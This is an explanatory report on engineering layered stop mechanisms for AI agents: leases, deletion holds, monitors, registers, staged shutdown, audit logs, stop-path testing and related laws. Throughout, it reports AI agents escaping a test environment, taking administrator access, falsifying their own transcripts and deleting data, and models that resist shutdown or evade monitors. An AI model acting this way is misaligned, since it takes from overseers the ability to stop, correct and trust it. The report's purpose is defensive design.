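### Leases and the calls they still allow

A stop command works only if somebody gives it, and OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for eleven days before an alert led the company to start stopping them. With a lease, the agent stops unless a supervisor keeps approving it. The supervisor gives the agent permission to act for 60 seconds and renews it every 20 seconds. If the supervisor withholds the renewal, crashes or loses its connection, the lease expires and the gateway closes. The gateway has to count down on its own clock. Clementine's thruster timeout failed because it ran on the processor that hung.

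In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar lease for AI chips, which would run only with a valid authorization, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need hardening against attempts to get around them.

The length of the lease limits how much the agent can do after renewals stop. At five tool calls a second, a 60-second lease allows up to

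5 × 60 = 300 further calls.

If the supervisor fails between two renewals, the agent can keep running for another 40 to 60 seconds, long enough to make 200 to 300 calls. A five-second lease, renewed every second or two, would cut the maximum to 25 calls, but a six-second network fault would then stop the agent unnecessarily. An explicit stop command is faster because the gateway cancels the lease immediately.

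Even 25 calls would be too many if one of them deleted a database, as happened at PocketOS, so irreversible actions need their own delay.

### A ten-minute hold on deletions

When the agent deletes a record, the database hides it but keeps it for ten minutes in a holding area that the agent cannot empty. The holding area erases records only while the agent's lease is valid. When the lease lapses, everything still in the holding area stays there until a person reviews it.

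Suppose the agent starts deleting the wrong customer records at five a second, and someone ends the lease renewals D seconds later. In the worst case, the agent keeps deleting for the full minute left on its lease. Without a hold, the company loses 5 × (D + 60) records. With the hold, it loses only the records that had waited ten minutes when the lease ran out, which is 5 × (D − 540), or none if D is less than 540.

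| Time until someone ends the renewals | Records lost without a hold | Records lost with a ten-minute hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 350 | 0 |
| 3 minutes | 1,200 | 0 |
| 12 minutes | 3,900 | 900 |
| 1 hour | 18,300 | 15,300 |

The hold prevents any loss if someone acts within nine minutes. After that it saves only the most recent 3,000 records, so it helps little when a mistake goes unnoticed for an hour.

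This is why the database should hide the records immediately. If they stayed visible during the hold, the company's service would work normally and nobody would have a reason to look. The supervisor should also alert someone when the holding area fills unusually fast.

A ten-minute delay is too short for the largest deletions. A request to delete a whole database should wait at least 48 hours, as deletions through Railway's website already did. In case nobody notices a mistake in time, the company also needs backups at another provider, under credentials that neither the agent nor the gateway holds. PocketOS recovered because Railway had copies at a second site.

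With a hold, the database stores up to 3,000 extra records at this rate, and a legitimate deletion takes ten minutes longer. The delay could matter if someone has to remove a leaked password, so staff, but not the agent, can release a deletion early. Email needs a different compromise because nobody can recall a sent message. A one-minute delay and a limit on the number of recipients would contain most mistakes without making customers wait long for an answer.

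### A watchdog that checks the work

The supervisor renews the lease only if a watchdog finds, using evidence from outside the agent, that the agent is doing its job. A *heartbeat*, a regular signal that the program is running, is not enough, because OpenClaw's harness was running normally while it deleted Yue's email.

To check progress, the watchdog queries the mail server to see whether customers' requests are being closed, and the code repository to see whether the agent's changes pass their tests. An agent that repeats the same failing step for several minutes loses its lease. To check behavior, the watchdog compares the gateway's record of calls with limits for the task, such as 20 deletions a minute and no attempts to read stored passwords. The company needs daily limits too, because an agent could stay under the per-minute limit at 19 deletions a minute and still make 9,120 deletions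 in an eight-hour day.

A second AI model can read the agent's commands and reasoning for problems that fixed limits miss. Bengio and colleagues describe products that work this way and stress that monitoring should not rely on the agent's own reports. But such monitors miss a great deal. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitor ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20. The evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

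A monitor that misses half of the hardest attacks is still worth having because it can end a lease that the fixed limits would have renewed. It should not be able to override those limits to keep a lease going.

### Finding every copy and cutting off its access

The supervisor keeps a register of every copy of the agent, every sub-agent the agent has started, every scheduled task and every job the agent has left running on another company's server. OpenAI needed such a list. Six days after reporting that the whole model family was shut down, it found a checkpoint it had overlooked. The gateway accepts calls only from registered copies, so a copy missing from the list cannot use the company's tools.

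Few companies seem to have a complete register of their agents. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary that connects business software, reports a survey of 306 security chiefs in which fewer than half could identify every agent they were running. MuleSoft sells a product that compiles such lists, so it benefits from this finding. Bengio and colleagues leave to future research how to retire an agent, including its credentials, sub-agents and background tasks.

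The company should also be able to revoke access at each tool, in case an agent has found a way around the gateway. The mail server, repository and database each give the agent its own account with limited permissions, which an administrator can close without affecting anyone else. Closing the account must also end open sessions and cancel jobs the tool has already accepted. Otherwise the agent's work could continue, just as later OpenAI agents used key material that earlier ones had left behind.

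### Pause, isolate, terminate

A single kind of stop would be too drastic for small problems. The design has three, and each includes the effects of the one before:

| Stop | What it does | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The gateway blocks all changes but still lets the agent read; the holding area freezes | Unexplained behavior |
| Isolate | The gateway blocks every call and all contact with other agents; the supervisor freezes the harness but preserves its memory | Signs of an intrusion or of agents working together |
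| Terminate | The supervisor kills every registered copy, cancels its jobs and closes its accounts | The agent evades the earlier stops, or investigators have finished with it |

None of these stops affects the staff's own access, unlike the 737 MAX cutout, which disconnected the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS. The isolation step preserves memory because Petro Rabigh probably lost its best evidence by removing the controller's processors. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "containment ladder" from IBM, which starts by slowing an agent's tool calls and ends with an irreversible kill switch.

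The watchdog can order a pause by itself, while a person decides on termination. MuleSoft argues that a person should make every decision to stop an agent. That would be too slow for this agent. OpenAI now gives its staff half an hour to show that an alert is false, and this agent makes 9,000 calls in that time. Pausing it first lets staff investigate without it making more calls.

The watchdog should act more readily when a false alarm costs less. As with braking in the Uber case, stopping the agent is the better choice when p × M > (1 − p) × F. Suppose stopping a real fault saves $20,000 on average. A needless pause costs $20 in staff time and delay, so pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above about 0.1%. A needless termination costs $2,000 in lost work and restarting, so terminating is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 9%.

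False alarms also take up staff attention. If each of 50 agents causes one false pause a week, and each pause takes ten minutes to review, the staff spend more than eight hours a week on them. With many more alarms than that, people would probably start dismissing them unread, as Therac-25 operators did. The agent also has to wait until someone has reviewed the alarm. MuleSoft, in announcing a competing product, claims that a false alarm wastes only a few seconds, which may be true of the restart alone.

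### Logs and the decision to restart

The gateway records every call, its time and the tool's response in storage under a separate account, where the gateway can add entries but not change or delete them. The gateway has to write the log because some of OpenAI's agents made their own transcripts show commands that had never run. The log should also include the full input to the model before each call, so that people can check whether the agent still had its instructions.

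A stop stays in force until a person lifts it. After a pause, one trained employee who has read the log can restart the agent. After isolation or termination, restarting also requires a second person from outside the team that runs the agent, and the two must record what caused the problem. Operators at Salem restarted the reactor without examining the printout that showed its breakers had failed, and Petro Rabigh restarted its plant while the intruders were still in its network.

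If the investigators do not find a cause, the agent can return with fewer permissions, for example reading the database but not changing it, until it has worked without trouble for a set time. Anthropic did something similar with the two models it withdrew in June 2026. Perez reports that it restored access in stages, after training a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the US government's order.

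### How the design itself could fail

The most likely weakness is a shared cloud account. A company might put the agent, gateway, supervisor, logs and backups in one account because that is cheaper and easier to manage. Anyone who obtained the administrator's login could then disable all of them, and OpenAI's agents did gain administrator access to part of its cloud systems. Because this agent changes code, it could also weaken the supervisor through an ordinary software update if the supervisor's program is in a repository the agent can edit. The Triton intruders similarly used the normal programming function to alter all three processors. The supervisor therefore needs its own cloud account and repository, and any change to it should require a physical security key.

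The supervisor could also become unreachable. All 50 agents would then stop within a minute, much as Waymo's cars did when they could not get answers from remote staff. A second supervisor would make this less likely. If each is unavailable 0.1% of the time, agents with one supervisor would be without it for almost nine hours a year. With two that fail independently, either of which can renew the leases, agents would be without both for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of the outages have a shared cause, that rises to about 53 minutes. Either supervisor must also be able to stop an agent, and the gateway must put a stop from one ahead of a renewal from the other. Otherwise an intruder who controlled one supervisor could keep the agent running.

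A stop could damage other services by leaving work half done. Databases can prevent this with a *transaction*, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Longer jobs need a written procedure for undoing them. Bengio and colleagues cite Google Cloud's proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that staff can reverse them together. Customers' emails should go to a queue handled by staff whenever the agent stops, or the company will hesitate to stop it.

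Finally, staff may turn the safeguards off. Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking because it could interfere with Uber's own system, and Petro Rabigh's staff left the controllers' keys in the "program" position. People running an AI agent will have similar reasons, such as a large data migration that keeps exceeding the deletion limit. A total ban on bypasses would probably lead to hidden ones. It is better to make the bypass a lease too, one that ends after an hour, requires approval from outside the team and shows a warning on the supervisor's screen while it lasts.

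### A proof test for the whole path

The test measures the time from the stop command to the agent's last external effect. The time at which the harness stopped would be a misleading result, because the PocketOS deletion ran on Railway's server. The company should test each version of the design as follows:

1. Start a test agent with the same harness, gateway and types of account as the real one. It sends email to a test mailbox, edits a test repository and deletes records from a test table, all at full speed.
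2. Have it start a sub-agent, a scheduled task and a long job on an outside server.
3. Instruct its model to ignore every stop message.
4. At a random moment, someone who does not work on the agent gives the stop command from an ordinary office computer or phone.
5. Record the last change at the mail server, repository, database and outside server, using their clocks and not the agent's log.
6. Keep watching for 24 hours, in case a scheduled task wakes up.
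7. Check that the test accounts reject their old credentials, the held deletions are intact, and neither the agent nor an unauthorized employee can restart it.

The company then repeats the test with a different part disabled each time: the stop command, the gateway's block, the process kill or the link to the supervisor. The NRC required the same kind of separate testing for trip devices after Salem.

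If the command reaches the gateway within two seconds and the longest job the gateway accepts takes 30, the last effect should come within 32 seconds. If the command fails and only the 60-second lease works, the limit is 60 + 30 = 90 seconds. A job that takes longer than 30 seconds breaks both limits, so the gateway should reject such jobs unless it can cancel them.

A few successful tests are weak evidence that the stop path is reliable. If n tests all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 30 successful tests, it could still be 10%. The company would need about 340 successful tests to show that the path is as reliable as the single shutdown channel in the earlier example, which failed on 0.88% of demands. Software can run most of these tests automatically. But the calculation holds only if real emergencies resemble the tests, and an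 agent that looks for weaknesses may create an emergency that no test covered.

### Principles, laws and products

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is the closest published match to this design. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, include Summer Yue, from whose inbox OpenClaw had deleted emails a few months earlier. A companion report on agents, in the same publication by Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten principles. The *interruptibility* principle says people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions without the agent being able to interfere. Developers should build stops outside the model's reasoning, the company using the agent should decide when to use them, and whoever controls the systems where the agent acts should undo its effects.

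These principles are voluntary, and the companion report does not cover agents that work as built but pursue the wrong goals. It describes leading developers as agreeing that an agent must not be able to tamper with its own shutdown. Perez, however, found that none of the frameworks Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have for managing the risks of advanced models provides for halting a model that is already running. The two findings are compatible because the report draws largely on technical guidance and products, whereas Perez examined the companies' formal commitments.

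Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these apply to an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on information services and Vietnam's AI law. Vietnam's law assigns responsibility most completely, because developers and providers must act after a serious incident and the authorities can order a suspension. None of the forty covers servers, processors or the power supply.

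The EU's stop button requirement, in Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, applies only to high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). These would include an agent that screens job applicants but probably not one that answers customers' email. Providers must build in oversight measures "when technically feasible" or identify measures for the company using the system to take, and people need only be able to stop the system "as appropriate and proportionate". According to Perez, the Act also doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped.

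The requirement is also not yet in force. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date for high-risk systems as 2 August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act, and the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed standards, which could still specify a stopping time and a test.

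The United States has no such law, but two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, suspend particular users and shut the model down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a stop. The company would have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had complied, and the government would verify its compliance. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

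This check is the bill's main advantage over the EU's rule, and it resembles a proof test carried out after the event. But the bill applies only to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and only to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. A business that only uses an agent would have no duties. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so a company in OpenAI's position might argue that the Hugging Face break-in did not count, although its agents had left the test environment. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that a model might resist a stop, for example by copying itself elsewhere. The bill treats such sabotage as a reason for the government to order a stop, but it doesn't require the stop to work despite the sabotage.

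Companies can already buy parts of the design. Salesforce sells MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, which blocks an agent at the *model proxy*, the gateway between an agent and its model. In its announcement, MuleSoft describes stops for a single request, a session, an agent or a whole customer account, and promises that once an operator has quarantined an agent, no proxy will pass on its traffic. The company told Axios that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

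MuleSoft's instructions for customers, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, are more cautious. The block works only at proxies where the customer has switched it on, and only on gateways the customer runs. It identifies an agent by an exact match to the digital token issued by the company's login system, so an agent using another agent's token could get past it. Cutting off the model prevents new decisions, but a script the agent has already started could keep running. Neither document gives a measured stopping time. MuleSoft sensibly advises customers to rehearse a stop and a restart on an agent outside the live system, but this would not test the live credentials.

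Customers seem to want such products before they are available. A post on the community site of ServiceNow, another business-software company, offered manual ways to stop agents because customers would not wait a month or two for the company's AI Kill Switch.

### Training agents to accept a stop

The company could also choose a model whose developer has trained it to accept being stopped. Unlike a gateway, an agent running on such a model could finish a half-written record, list the jobs it had started and hand them over in order. It would also be less likely to look for a way around the gateway, and it might stop even in a place the company had forgotten to protect.

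Perez reviews several theoretical results that limit what training can guarantee. An agent that learns from rewards may learn from repeated interruptions to avoid them, or even to seek them, and only some learning methods prevent this. Penalizing the agent for ignoring a stop doesn't guarantee that it will obey either, because one group of researchers proved that no finite penalty is always large enough. If the penalty is 1,000 points, an agent that expects 1,001 points from finishing its task still has a reason to continue. The designer therefore has to rank the stop above every other goal, and even that works only if the surrounding systems can bring the agent's unfinished work to a safe state.

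The shutdown experiments also give practical evidence of the limits, since some models' compliance depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. Training can also make an agent too obedient, like the one that shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's name. The supervisor can check a person's login, but a model often can judge only by the text of a message.

Training is therefore useful for an orderly stop, but the company should not count it as an independent channel when it estimates how often the stop will fail. A fault or an attack that makes the agent misbehave may also make it ignore stop messages. The company can measure what training adds by repeating the proof test without the instruction to ignore stop messages. An agent that obeys these messages should leave less unfinished work, but the time limits should hold in both versions of the test.
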